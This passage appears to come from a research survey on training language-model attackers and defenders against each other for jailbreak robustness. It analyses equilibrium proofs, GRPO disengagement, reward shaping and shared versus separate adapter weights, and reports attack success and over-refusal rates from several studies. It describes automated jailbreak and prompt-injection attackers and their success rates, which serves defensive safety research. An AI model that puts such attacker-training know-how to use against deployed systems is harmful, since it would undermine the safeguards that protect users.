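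The researchers prove that remembering a fixed number of recent messages doesn't solve this in general, because the message that matters may have come earlier. The defender needs a running record of what the conversation has revealed. If that record keeps every relevant distinction, and some further assumptions hold, the defender can be perfectly safe and still give useful answers.

They also extend the always-refuse result to conversations. If the game scores only harmful conversations, a defender that refuses everything gets the best possible score. They propose considering only defenders that never fail and choosing the one with the highest worst-case helpfulness.

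Their experiments, which included harmless training prompts, fell far short of that goal. On WildJailbreak, training a Gemma model as a defender reduced the success rate of the original model's attacks from 42.1% to 36.2%, but raised refusals of harmless prompts from 0.1% to 10.6%. A Qwen model did better, with attack success falling from 15.4% to 7.3% and refusals rising from 1.4% to 6.7%.

### MAGIC's stronger equilibrium

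Wen and colleagues use a stricter definition called a subgame perfect equilibrium. The defender must give a best reply to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends, and the attacker must choose the best attack against that defender.

Wen and colleagues define a reply as safe if its reward is at least 0. Their theorem assumes that the defender always has a safe reply available, such as a refusal, so the best reply to any prompt must also be safe. A defender that produces one of several replies can earn the best possible average reward only if every reply it might give is a best one, so all of those replies are safe.

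This rules out random replies. In the toy game it also rules out always refusing, because the best reply to a harmless prompt is to help, even if the attacker never sends one.

The result now follows mostly from the definition of equilibrium. The proof never uses the condition that the attacker is also playing its best response. It shows that a defender that gives the best reply to every prompt is safe on every prompt, but the problem is how to produce such a defender. In training, the defender earns rewards only on the prompts it receives, so its behaviour on all other prompts depends on how well it generalises.

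Wen and colleagues say that computing an exact equilibrium is generally intractable for large language models, so they approximate one by training the attacker and defender in turns. To track progress, they tested attackers and defenders from different stages of training against each other on 320 HarmBench prompts. The attacker improved early on, but then its attacks became harder to improve. Wen and colleagues interpret this as the game reaching an equilibrium.

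An attacker that had got stuck would produce the same pattern. In the group's tests, the defender was also still vulnerable to outside attacks. AutoDAN-Turbo, an automated attack that develops its own strategies, succeeded against the trained seven-billion-parameter defender 55% of the time, down from 75% for the original model. GPT-4o judged these tests, while a different model had supplied the training rewards, so disagreement between the judges may explain some of the successes. But the defender could be at the equilibrium the theorem describes only if that disagreement explained nearly all of them.

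### Global and local equilibria

The safety theorems are about global equilibria, where neither side could gain by switching to any other strategy. Gradient training changes a model's weights in small steps, so it can settle at a local equilibrium, where no small change helps either side but a large one might.

Oliehoek and colleagues studied this problem in generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces fake data and another tries to detect it. They warn that a local equilibrium can be arbitrarily far from a global one. More computing power may not help, because the trouble comes from allowing only small steps.

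The mediocre stable state in the two-family example is only a local equilibrium, so an attacker that searches better could break the standoff over family 1. When the attacker in the toy game may send only harmful prompts, however, always refusing is a global equilibrium, and no attacker could make the defender more helpful. That would require changing the reward or the mix of prompts.

Oliehoek and colleagues also show that in a finite game where players can randomise, every local equilibrium is global, because a player with a better strategy available can gain by using it slightly more often. A language model already randomises among its possible texts, and a length limit makes the number of texts finite, so it may seem that an attacker should never get stuck.

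However, the attacker has to discover which text to make more likely, and reinforcement learning learns only from text the model has produced. Liu's group gives half of Self-RedTeam's 26,000 seeds to the attacker to rewrite and sends the rest to the defender unchanged, so one pass produces about 13,000 attacker-written prompts. If the attacker has a one-in-a-million chance of writing a particular kind of successful attack each time, it has only about a 1.3% chance of writing one during that pass. A small shift towards that attack would help the attacker, but training would probably never find it.

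Oliehoek and colleagues define a resource-bounded Nash equilibrium, which fits this situation better. In this equilibrium, neither player can find a better strategy with the search method and computing power it has. The definition also covers searches that fail for reasons other than small steps, such as running out of time. It is close to Pollack and Blair's meta-game, in which players can make only the changes their training allows.

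If both players can always find a reply within $\varepsilon$ of the best one, a resource-bounded equilibrium is provably also within $\varepsilon$ of a global one. For language models, the strength of any safety guarantee would then depend on how well the attacker searches. A weak attacker can reach a resource-bounded equilibrium with a weak defender.

### Does training converge?

None of this work proves that training two language models with gradient steps will lead to a global equilibrium. Liu's group says its theorem doesn't guarantee convergence. The defender's rate of harmless replies levels off near 100% and its benchmark scores improve, which the researchers cite as evidence that training heads in the right direction. But the rate of harmless replies depends on which attacker the defender faces.

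*The Attacker in the Mirror* argues that a model playing both attacker and defender may settle on a compromise that weakens it in both roles. *Reflections and Fragments* leaves convergence in multi-turn training to future work.

The convergence proofs that exist are for simpler procedures. In *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens* (2025), one model generates difficult inputs and another learns to classify inputs as harmful or harmless. The paper proves that, with a suitable penalty setting, each update reduces the pair's distance from equilibrium by at least a fixed proportion. But the proof treats the players as probability distributions that can change freely. In a neural network, the same weights affect many probabilities at once, so the proof doesn't apply to training the weights.

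Gradient methods have a more limited guarantee. *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (2019) analyses training in which one player takes gradient steps to lower a score while the other takes gradient steps to raise it. Apart from some degenerate cases, the points where training can stably settle are exactly those that are locally optimal under a definition for games in which one player moves first. Training that settles may therefore have found only a local solution.

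*Toward Optimal LLM Alignments Using Two-Player Games* (2024) analyses an attacker and a defender more directly. In each round of its theoretical algorithm, each player finds the exact strategy that maximizes its reward minus a penalty for moving away from its previous strategy. The paper proves that each player's average strategy across all rounds converges to an equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, two players might keep cycling through the three moves. On average each plays every move a third of the time, which is the equilibrium, but at any given moment each is easy to beat. If a developer releases only the final defender, the guarantee doesn't apply to it.

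*Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (2023) keeps a population of attackers and defenders, looks for the strongest way to combine them, and guarantees approximate convergence. Oliehoek and colleagues use a related method that repeatedly adds new strategies to a game and solves it again. They caution that part of the full game may always remain undiscovered, and that finding it could reveal a very poor worst case for one player.

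## What happens when one side wins too easily?

Suppose an attacker writes sixteen attacks on one subject and the defender refuses them all. Some may have come close to working, but the judge gives them all the same score. Group-based training relies on score differences within the group, so it can't favour the better attacks. This disengagement leaves the attacker weak and the defender without stronger attacks to train against.

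### When every attempt earns the same reward

GRPO scores each attempt against the others in its group, so the attacker learns nothing from a group of sixteen attempts that all fail or all succeed. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) warns that loss and accuracy curves can look stable while this happens.

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that a group of sixteen has mixed results is

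$$1-(1-p)^{16}-p^{16}$$

The middle term is the chance that every attempt fails, and the last is the chance that every attempt succeeds.

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Groups of 8 with mixed results | Groups of 16 with mixed results |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 57% | 81% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.6% |

An attacker that succeeds 10% of the time can learn from four in five groups of attempts. At 0.1%, it needs about 63 groups, or 1,000 attempts, to get one it can learn from. The figures are the same for success rates of 90% and 99.9%, respectively.

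*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) describes a system whose attacker writes a group of sixteen attacks for each of 96 harmful behaviours. At a 10% success rate, about 78 of the groups would contain both successes and failures, but at 0.1% only one or two would. The system trains its defender only when it has at least four successful examples, so both sides stall if the attacker is weak enough.

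These figures also assume that every behaviour is equally hard to attack. Any variation in difficulty lowers the share of mixed groups. In the extreme case, attacks always work for one behaviour in ten and never for the rest. The average success rate is still 10%, but no group is mixed and the attacker learns nothing.

The size of the update also varies among mixed groups. A single success among sixteen attempts gets an advantage of about +3.9, while eight successes get +1 each, for a total of +8. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) derives the general result that the update is largest when half the attempts succeed. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) calls this a natural curriculum, because training concentrates on prompts at the edge of the model's ability. But the algorithm only ignores prompts that are too easy or too hard, and doesn't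 supply better ones.

Each of the defender's groups consists of several replies to one attack. If an attack works so well that every reply is harmful, the defender learns nothing from it, even though the attack exposes the weakness it most needs to fix. Self-RedTeam's batch-wide comparison reduces this problem.

Groups in which every attempt earns the same reward are common in ordinary reasoning training. *EP-GRPO* (2026) found them in 59% of training steps in a run on mathematics problems with eight attempts each, rising from 54% early in training to 62% late. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found that models did worse at checkpoints where they failed every attempt on more of the problems, with a correlation of −0.86. That doesn't prove the failed groups held the models back, since a weaker model would also fail more often. Neither setting had an opponent that could adjust the difficulty.

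In evolutionary computation, disengaged populations drift at random, but a language model may move back towards its starting point. GRPO can apply the penalty for moving away from the reference model separately from the reward. In that case, when all the rewards are equal, only the penalty still changes the weights. Long disengagement could therefore undo some of what an attacker had learned.

One proposed fix is to add made-up failures to a group in which every attempt succeeded. With one added failure, sixteen successes each get the same advantage of about +0.24, so training still doesn't favor the best one. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) shows that adding more failures increases this advantage, but cautions that a larger advantage doesn't lead to better performance.

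A failing attacker needs a way to rank its failures. *TRCA* (2026) does this for AI agents on long tasks by scoring the intermediate steps, since one failed attempt may get further than another. A single-prompt attack has no intermediate steps, but a judge can grade how much the defender revealed.

### How AdvGRPO keeps the attacker in the contest

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, use graded rewards in their system, AdvGRPO. The judge, GPT-4.1, rates the defender's reply from 0 to 10 for how well it serves the harmful request ($a$), how harmful its content is ($c$) and how detailed it is ($d$). The attack reward is

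$$\mathcal{A} = \frac{a\,(c+d)}{200}$$

A partial answer with ratings of 8, 3 and 5 earns the attacker 0.32, more than a refusal does. A group of plain refusals can still tie near zero.

The attacker receives a separate reward for writing prompts that keep to the harmful objective, follow the assigned strategy and read fluently. It can increase this reward even when every attack fails, but it may learn only to write better prompts that the defender still refuses.

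Adding the two rewards before comparing attempts could let prompt quality outweigh attack success. Suppose four attacks earn attack rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 0.1, and prompt rewards of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. AdvGRPO gives the prompt reward half weight, so the totals are 0.45, 0.45, 0.05 and 0.15. The only attack that made any progress falls below the average of 0.275, so training would discourage it.

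AdvGRPO instead uses a method called GDPO, which normalises each reward separately before combining them. In the example, the partly successful attack gets about +1.7 for success and −0.5 for prompt quality, and its total of +1.2 is the only positive one. The drawback is that very small differences count as much as large ones. If the attack had earned 0.01 instead of 0.1, its advantage would be the same, even if that 0.01 were only noise in the judge's ratings.

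The seven-billion-parameter attacker first trains for 200 steps against GPT-4.1, and this training raises its success rate on AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, from 15.8% to 72.5%. The attacker and the defender, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then train against each other for up to 500 steps, alternating every ten steps. Harmless requests make up half of each defender batch.

Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the defender dominated when both models started untrained. They explain that deflecting weak attacks is easier than discovering new ones. The defender has usually had safety training already and can fall back on refusing, while the attacker has to find a specific attack that works.

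Training the attacker first gives it the advantage instead, but the defender can still learn. The untrained Qwen defender fails on 85.9% of WildJailbreak's adversarial harmful prompts. If it failed that often on every attack in training, about 70% of its groups of eight replies would still contain both safe and harmful ones. In an example run, the attacker's reward started high and fell as the defender improved. Both sides' rewards then fluctuated before levelling off after about 500 steps.

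Other projects also give the attacker a head start. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) teaches it basic attacks before reinforcement learning. In *AgentSafeEvo* (2026), the attacker first learns from examples, after which its attacks on the untrained defender succeed 55.8% of the time. After training, the final attacker succeeds against the final defender 49.8% of the time. The two were thus nearly evenly matched at both points, although both had become much stronger.

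*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI system for prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads. The attacker can try drafts on the defender before submitting one, which can make training useful even when a single attempt would almost always fail. If each draft had a 1% chance of working, at least one of fifty independent drafts would work about 40% of the time. In the controlled experiments, the attacker also had no refusal training, and the defender was a smaller model. The attacker's success rate fell when the defender learned to resist a strategy and recovered when the attacker found another. This pattern is evidence against disengagement, though cycling could produce similar dips.

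### What three runs can show

Bullwinkel and colleagues removed parts of AdvGRPO one at a time to find out which ones mattered. They trained each version three times for 300 steps, with a different random seed each time. The table gives the mean attack success rate in per cent, plus or minus the standard deviation across the three runs.

| Version | WildJailbreak | HarmBench | DAN | WildGuardTest |
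|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 21.8 ± 5.4 | 4.9 ± 1.2 | 22.9 ± 5.8 | 1.9 ± 0.6 |
| Attacker not trained first | 32.1 ± 16.9 | 7.1 ± 1.5 | 29.4 ± 6.0 | 3.1 ± 2.2 |
| Rewards not normalised separately | 30.4 ± 14.9 | 5.9 ± 5.0 | 27.3 ± 4.3 | 2.1 ± 1.4 |
| Turns of one step instead of ten | 22.9 ± 6.6 | 6.0 ± 1.8 | 28.2 ± 5.9 | 1.9 ± 0.5 |

On WildJailbreak, skipping the attacker's early training raised the mean by 10.3 points. But the standard error of that difference is about 10 points, and with so few runs, a 95% confidence interval extends nearly 40 points either way. The evidence for separate normalisation is no stronger, with a difference of 8.6 points and a standard error of about 9. The results are therefore compatible with either component having a large benefit or no benefit.

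The full recipe has the lowest mean on all four tests, tied on WildGuardTest with the version that used one-step turns. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the four tests measure the same few defenders, and a weak defender will probably do badly on several of them.

The larger spread may be more informative than the means. Two runs at about 22% and one at about 52% would give the mean and standard deviation reported for the untrained attacker. In that case, two runs would have matched the full recipe and one would have gone badly wrong, as one might expect if disengagement sets in by chance. But runs at about 15%, 32% and 49% would give the same figures. Even if both versions were equally variable, a gap in spread this large would appear about one time in eleven under the usual statistical assumptions.

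Starting with an untrained attacker also didn't stop the defender from learning. After training, WildJailbreak attacks succeeded against it 32.1% of the time on average, down from 85.9%. If the defender dominated those runs, either it had first learned a good deal or the attacker still won often enough to teach it something. None of the versions became noticeably more likely to refuse harmless requests, and they answered between 95.6% and 96.9% of XSTest's safe prompts on average.

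### Does a stronger attacker help?

Bullwinkel and colleagues also trained the same defender against attackers with seven and fourteen billion parameters. They took the figures for Self-RedTeam and AdvGame from Paulus and colleagues, who had trouble with GRPO in their own experiments. The first four columns give attack success rates as percentages, and the last two give the percentage of harmless prompts the defender answered.

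| Defender | WildJailbreak | HarmBench | DAN | WildGuardTest | Harmless WildJailbreak | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 85.9 | 18.8 | 39.3 | 23.7 | 99.2 | 95.6 |
| Self-RedTeam | 41.1 | 16.8 | 36.6 | 22.0 | 98.4 | 82.8 |
| AdvGame | 8.5 | 4.7 | 10.3 | 1.2 | 94.4 | 81.2 |
| AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | 31.7 | 8.1 | 25.7 | 2.0 | 95.6 | 95.6 |
| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | 21.2 | 4.7 | 24.0 | 1.7 | 88.8 | 93.6 |

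Training against the larger attacker produced a defender that was safer on every test, which fits the idea that a weak attacker limits how much its defender improves. But each AdvGRPO row comes from a single run. The two rows differ by 10.5 points on WildJailbreak, while two runs of the full recipe in the earlier experiment would typically differ by about 6.

The defender trained against the larger attacker also refused more harmless prompts. It answered 88.8% of those in WildJailbreak, down from 95.6% with the smaller attacker, so some of the gain in safety may come from extra caution. AdvGame blocked far more attacks on WildJailbreak and DAN than AdvGRPO did, but answered fewer of XSTest's safe prompts. AdvGRPO's attackers relied on a narrow set of framings, which may help explain its weak results on DAN.

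An attacker's success rate can also be a misleading measure of its strength, because it counts only whether each attack succeeds, not how useful the reply is. In *CHASE* (2026), the attacker's success rate rose from 51% to 76% over three rounds of training, while its average score on StrongREJECT, which measures how useful a harmful reply is, fell from 0.47 to 0.22. On attacks held out from training, the average StrongREJECT score fell from 0.27 to 0.12, which suggests that the defender kept improving.

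### Rewarding an attacker for not winning every time

Work on disengagement predates language models. Cartlidge and Seth Bullock proposed limiting how much the stronger side gains from winning. They called this reduced virulence, after the way parasites can become less deadly because those that kill their hosts too quickly have less time to spread.

Let $x$ be a competitor's share of wins divided by the share of the best competitor on its side. Its reward is

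$$f(x,\lambda)=\frac{2x}{\lambda}-\frac{x^2}{\lambda^2}$$

The parameter $\lambda$, between 0.5 and 1, sets the fraction of the best competitor's wins at which the reward peaks. When $\lambda$ is 1, winning more always earns more. When $\lambda$ is 0.75, the highest reward goes to a competitor that wins three quarters as often as the best one. The best competitor gets 0.89, the same as a competitor with half as many wins. When $\lambda$ is 0.5, the best competitor gets nothing.

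Cartlidge tested this in a simple game between strings of 100 binary digits, where the string with more 1s wins. He gave one side an advantage by making 90% of its mutations produce a 1, compared with 50% for the other. With ordinary rewards, a typical run disengaged within 50 generations and never recovered. With $\lambda$ at 0.75, the two sides stayed engaged throughout.

But lowering the virulence parameter $\lambda$ after the sides had disengaged didn't help them re-engage. All the winners had the same score, so the formula gave them all the same reward whatever $\lambda$ was. The sides could re-engage only by chance, and in 30 runs per setting, the time this took didn't depend on $\lambda$. Virulence therefore has to be reduced before the sides disengage.

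Letting competitors win less also weakens the pressure to improve. In a version Cartlidge set up so that the players always stayed engaged, they averaged 99.1 ones out of 100 with ordinary rewards, 94.8 with $\lambda$ at 0.75 and 75.1 with $\lambda$ at 0.5. But disengagement can do more harm. When one side always won, the other drifted back to about 50 ones, whereas strings that evolved against random opponents averaged about 60.

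Reduced virulence may also help with other failures. In a more complicated game based on coin tosses, ordinary rewards made one side alternate between two specialised strategies. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, that side settled on a general strategy that could handle both outcomes.

Applying the method to an attacker language model would guard against the attacker winning too often. In AdvGRPO, however, the defender dominated when both models started untrained. If no attack succeeds, the formula can't rank the attackers. A developer would have to apply it to the defender instead, which would mean rewarding the defender for sometimes giving harmful answers, the behaviour that safety training is supposed to remove. A developer could handicap only a practice copy of the defender and not the released model, but the attacker might then learn to exploit weaknesses that only the copy has.

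### Choosing tests that separate learners

Another approach is to reward a test for being useful. In *Coevolution for Problem Simplification*, Haith, Colombano and colleagues evolved programs to steer a simulated craft and stop it at a target. They also evolved the problems, which were the craft's starting positions and speeds. A problem received no reward if no program solved it. Otherwise, its reward was one divided by the number of programs that solved it, so a problem that only one program could solve received the most.

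Easy problems spread at first because they were the only ones the programs could solve. Harder ones replaced them as the programs improved, without the researchers having to set a schedule. Training on the full range of difficulty from the start worked less well, leaving the best programs with an average score of only 15 out of 100.

But a test that produces different results isn't always useful. Bongard and Lipson (2005), in *‘Managed Challenge’ Alleviates Disengagement in Co-evolutionary System Identification*, evolved models of a hidden system and looked for tests on which the models' predictions differed. Sometimes the predictions differed because all the models were wrong. Every model then scored badly against the real system's response, and the scores again didn't show which model was better. Bongard and Lipson stored such tests in a "test bank" and brought them back when the best model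 had improved enough for them to be useful.

Haith's group wanted problems that separated one program from another, but GRPO compares several replies from a single model. An attack is therefore informative for the defender if it beats some of those replies and not others. An attack that beats every reply could go into a test bank until the defender starts to resist it.

### What researchers have tried on language models

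Versions of these ideas are common in training for reasoning and coding, where one model, the challenger, sets problems for another, the solver. *R-Zero* gives the challenger the most when half of the solver's answers agree with its most common answer. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) uses the same reward:

$$r = 1-2\left|p-\tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

where $p$ is the share of answers that agree. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) rewards coding problems only if the solver passes some of the tests but not all. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) comes closest to separating learners, because its challenger also earns a reward when several variants of the solver disagree.

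*SPICE* (2025) compared four rewards for the challenger on reasoning tasks, including one that increased with the solver's failure rate. The best results came from a reward based on how much the solver's answers varied.

*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) describes a setup closer to reduced virulence. The challenger plants bugs in software and gets more reward for harder ones, but it is penalized if the solver never fixes them. With eight attempts per bug, the challenger does best when each attempt has about a 20% chance of success. At 1%, all eight attempts would fail about 92% of the time, so the challenger would usually be penalized.

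The same paper explains how such a challenger could keep its ideal solve rate while the solver stops learning anything useful. If the solver finds long multiplication difficult, for instance, the challenger can hold the solve rate steady by adding digits, and the solver never practises anything else. The result is much like a mediocre stable state, but reached without disengagement. Stalling also happens in practice. *Tool-R0* (2026), which matches tasks to the solver's ability, reports that self-play with smaller models often converges within a few rounds.

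Safety researchers have mostly continued to reward the attacker for every win. Self-RedTeam, Wallace and colleagues, *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* and *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) all do this. No published attacker–defender run appears to have used Cartlidge's formula or rewarded an attacker specifically for splitting the defender's replies.

A mathematics problem that the solver always fails may be too hard for now, but an attack that always works exposes an urgent weakness in the defender. Rewarding the attacker most for a 50% success rate would discourage such attacks. A developer could instead reward the attacker for every win and use mixed results only to choose which attacks the defender trains on with GRPO. For attacks that beat every reply, the developer could train the defender to imitate a safe answer, which doesn't require any of its own replies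 to have succeeded.

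## Does using one model for both roles weaken the contest?

Self-RedTeam uses one set of weights for both roles, so every update that trains the attacker also changes the defender. In *The Attacker in the Mirror*, La Malfa and colleagues argue that the two roles pull the weights in opposite directions, leaving the model in a "stagnant middle ground" where it attacks and defends poorly. No other work on training language models this way claims a mediocre stable state so directly. If the argument is right, a contest could stall even with good rewards and evenly matched sides. Paulus and colleagues avoid the problem by training two separate models, as do Wen and colleagues.

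### How the updates might collide

Let $x$ be the attacker's prompt, $y$ the defender's reply and $r$ the defender's reward, so that the attacker's reward is $-r$. The shared weights $\theta$ then move in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)-\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(x)\big)\big]$$

The first gradient changes how likely the defender is to give that reply, and the second changes how likely the attacker is to write that prompt. La Malfa and colleagues consider two cases:

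- **The defender resists the attack**, so $r$ is positive. The update makes the safe reply more likely and the attack less likely. The model learns to avoid prompts it can already handle, which they call self-consistency, and doesn't look for stronger ones.
- **The attack succeeds**, so $r$ is negative. The update makes the attack more likely and the harmful reply less likely. It reinforces the attack while removing the weakness that made it work.

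They also give a formula for how training the defender affects the attacker. If $J_D$ and $J_A$ are the two roles' expected rewards and $\eta$ is the size of a small training step, then

$$J_A(\theta+\eta\nabla J_D)\approx J_A(\theta)+\eta\,\nabla J_A\cdot\nabla J_D$$

The dot product of the two gradients is positive if they point in similar directions and negative if they point in opposite ones. A step that trains only the defender can therefore help or hurt the attacker.

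### Checking the argument

Both cases also occur when the two roles have separate weights. A separate attacker writes failed attacks less often and successful ones more often, and so moves on to attacks that still work. A separate defender learns to resist the attack that has just beaten it. The two changes are also compatible in a shared model, which can become more likely to write a prompt and less likely to answer it harmfully.

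The first case applies to refusals under Self-RedTeam's actual rewards, which give the defender points for refusing a harmful prompt. It doesn't apply to them in the simplified game behind the safety theorem, where a refusal earns 0 and so produces no update.

La Malfa and colleagues define the attacker's objective as the negative of the defender's, $J_A=-J_D$. With shared weights, the full gradients of these objectives are opposites, so they sum to zero and the model would never learn anything. Their dot product is $-\lVert\nabla J_D\rVert^2$, which can't be positive, so training the defender could never help the attacker.

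Self-RedTeam computes each role's gradient only from the text that role wrote and holds the opponent's text fixed, so it doesn't add up full gradients. *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning* (2024) describes an earlier system that also used one model for both roles and held the opponent fixed when computing each role's gradient. The update La Malfa and colleagues give is the sum of two such gradients, so it describes the training correctly but doesn't match the objectives in their formula.

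Call the role-wise gradients $g_D$ and $g_A$. A small step along $g_D$ changes the attacker's expected reward by about

$$\eta\,\big(g_A\cdot g_D-\lVert g_D\rVert^2\big)$$

The second term is the effect of facing a better defender, which also occurs with separate models. Only the first term comes from sharing weights. It is negative if training the model to defend makes it worse at writing attacks, and positive if it makes it better. The argument holds only if this term is negative, and neither case shows that it is.

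Sharing weights could still create a mediocre stable state that separate models would avoid. With separate weights, training settles only where the attacker's gradient $g_A$ and the defender's gradient $g_D$ are both zero, but with shared weights it can also settle where the two add to zero. Suppose a model had a single weight, and it attacked best when the weight was 1 and defended best when it was −1. If each role's gradient pulled the weight toward that role's best value with the same strength per unit of distance, the weight would settle at 0, and the model would perform worse in both roles than two separate models would.

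A language model has billions of weights, however, and it receives different instructions in each role. La Malfa and colleagues omit the instructions from their notation for simplicity, but the instructions may keep the roles separate. If a model used entirely different weights under each instruction, $g_A\cdot g_D$ would be zero and neither role could interfere with the other. Real networks reuse many of their weights, so some interference is plausible. For example, training the defender to refuse might make the model less likely to write harmful prompts as the attacker. A small model may be less able to keep the two behaviours separate.

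*The Attacker in the Mirror* draws its evidence for this interference from comparing Self-RedTeam with a method that gives each role its own trainable weights. It doesn't measure the interference itself.

### A separate adapter for each role

La Malfa and colleagues propose a remedy called Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play, which freezes the base model and gives each role its own adapter, a small set of extra trainable weights. The adapters use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds the product of two thin matrices to a large frozen one. For a 2,048 × 2,048 matrix, an adapter of rank 32 has about 131,000 weights, compared with 4.2 million in the full matrix.

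Each role's update now changes only that role's adapter, though the attacker and defender still affect each other through the prompts and replies they write. The researchers kept Self-RedTeam's instructions, WildGuard judge and source of seed prompts, and trained Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters for 100 to 200 steps. The adapters made the models about 1% to 3% larger.

The attackers were compared by having each one rewrite 100 harmful requests and sending the results to the untrained base model. Each method's attacker was also tested against the other method's defender. GPT-5.4 judged whether the reply gave substantial harmful help. The table shows attack success rates in per cent.

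| Attacker | 3B, against base model | 3B, against the other method's defender | 7B, against base model | 7B, against the other method's defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | 18 | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| Separate adapters | 35 | 17 | 24 | 18 |

The attackers with separate adapters did better in all four comparisons. With 100 prompts each, the 95% confidence intervals run from about 5 to 29 points for the 17-point difference at 3B, and from about 5 to 25 points for the 15-point difference at 7B. These intervals account only for the choice of prompts, and another training run might have produced a better or worse attacker.

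In cross-play, Self-RedTeam's defender faced a stronger attacker than the adapter defender did, which seems to explain most of the gap between their results. At 3B, the stronger attacker succeeded 35% of the time against the base model and 17% against Self-RedTeam's defender, a reduction of about half. The adapter defender cut the weaker attacker's success from 18% to 6%, a reduction of two thirds. At 7B, the reductions were a quarter for Self-RedTeam's defender and a third for the adapter defender. The two defenders were therefore closer than the raw cross-play figures suggest, although La Malfa and colleagues conclude from those figures that Self-RedTeam's defender is much more permissive.

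The reason the adapter attackers were stronger is less clear. GPT-5.4 also compared the attacks themselves and found that the 3B Self-RedTeam attacker often wrote comments about improving a prompt instead of a usable prompt, so part of the gap at that size comes from failing to do the task at all. The 7B Self-RedTeam attacker usually wrote coherent prompts, but they were more obviously harmful than the adapter attacker's and shorter, averaging 90 tokens compared with 251.

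Attackers like these could result from conflicting updates or from training all the weights of a small model. The 3B Self-RedTeam model averaged 67.1% on five reasoning benchmarks, compared with 74.5% for the base model and 73.8% for the adapter model. Freezing the base model protects its general abilities whether or not the roles share an adapter. The learning rates also differed between the two methods. La Malfa and colleagues didn't train a version with one shared adapter or one with two full models, either of which would have helped separate these explanations.

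### The advantage shrinks in larger models

The researchers also tested the defenders on standard benchmarks. The table gives attack success rates in per cent, using the adversarial part of each benchmark that has one.

| Model | WildJailbreak | DAN | HarmBench | WildGuardTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, before training | 94.9 | 67.7 | 24.1 | 28.2 |
| 3B, Self-RedTeam | 88.5 | 60.3 | 15.6 | 23.4 |
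| 3B, separate adapters | 72.1 | 32.0 | 8.8 | 12.2 |
| 7B, before training | 89.7 | 61.3 | 23.4 | 27.9 |
| 7B, Self-RedTeam | 72.6 | 42.3 | 15.6 | 17.8 |
| 7B, separate adapters | 75.6 | 38.3 | 15.6 | 16.9 |
| 14B, before training | 84.5 | 64.7 | 11.9 | 14.6 |
| 14B, Self-RedTeam | 66.1 | 46.7 | 5.6 | 11.6 |
| 14B, separate adapters | 70.6 | 44.6 | 9.3 | 13.1 |

Separate adapters have a large advantage at 3B, but the results are mixed at 7B. At 14B, the shared model does better on three of the four tests. This fits the idea that larger models have more capacity to keep the roles separate. But Self-RedTeam's losses on the reasoning benchmarks follow the same pattern, with no loss at 14B. Damage from full fine-tuning would therefore explain the results equally well.

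Adapter size also mattered. With a rank of 16 instead of 32, WildJailbreak attacks on the 3B defender succeeded 86.7% of the time, only slightly below the 88.5% for Self-RedTeam. The roles were just as separate in that run, so separation can't fully explain the larger adapter's advantage.

Adapter training could also collapse. The 7B defender with a rank-32 adapter worked normally after 50 steps, but after 100 it failed on every WildJailbreak and DAN attack and answered only 3% of XSTest's safe prompts. La Malfa and colleagues report that collapsed models typically write long strings of exclamation marks. Their main 7B results come from a rank-16 run that didn't collapse.

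Self-RedTeam did much worse in these tests than in its developers' own. Liu's group reports that training lowered the 7B model's attack success rate on WildJailbreak from 86.4% to 48.9%, but La Malfa and colleagues measured a drop from 89.7% to 72.6%. The starting points are similar, so the difference comes mostly from the trained model or from how the two groups ran it. The adapters would have had no advantage on this test, at any size, against a Self-RedTeam model as strong as the one Liu's group reports.

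The group's October follow-up, *Reflections and Fragments*, gives better evidence that both roles can improve with separate adapters. On held-out harmful requests, training raised a Qwen attacker's success against the base model from 17% to 29%, while the trained defender cut the base attacker's success from 17% to 7.7%. A Gemma model also improved in both roles. But the study didn't train a shared model, so it doesn't show that sharing would have prevented these gains.

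### The case for sharing

Liu's group chose a shared model partly to save memory. That is a good reason not to train two full models, but a weak reason not to use adapters, which also need only one copy of the base model.

Stability is a better reason to use one model for both roles. Liu's group moved from Llama to Qwen models without changing the learning rate, batch size or drift penalty. The researchers contrast this with two adapter-based safety methods that depend heavily on the model's architecture and on which layers the developer modifies. Neither method trains an attacker and a defender against each other, but the collapses that La Malfa and colleagues saw suggest that adapters can be fragile in that kind of training too.

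Self-RedTeam also makes sharing one model easier by normalising each role's rewards separately. Suppose 10 of 100 attacks succeed, and the attacker earns 1 for a success and −1 for a failure. The raw rewards would push 90 prompts down and only 10 up. After normalisation, each success has an advantage of +3 and each failure about −0.33, so the total pushes up and down are equal. The defender gets the same numbers with the signs reversed. Normalisation doesn't remove a conflict between the attacker's and defender's gradients, though.

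If an attacker put no pressure on a defender that shares its model, self-play would work no better than training the defender on fixed prompts. Liu's group first compared the two without the supervised training on everyday prompts. On WildJailbreak, self-play lowered the attack success rate from 59.4% to 31.8% for the 7B Qwen model, from 51.4% to 27.2% for the 14B model, and from 68.1% to 51.0% for the 3B model.

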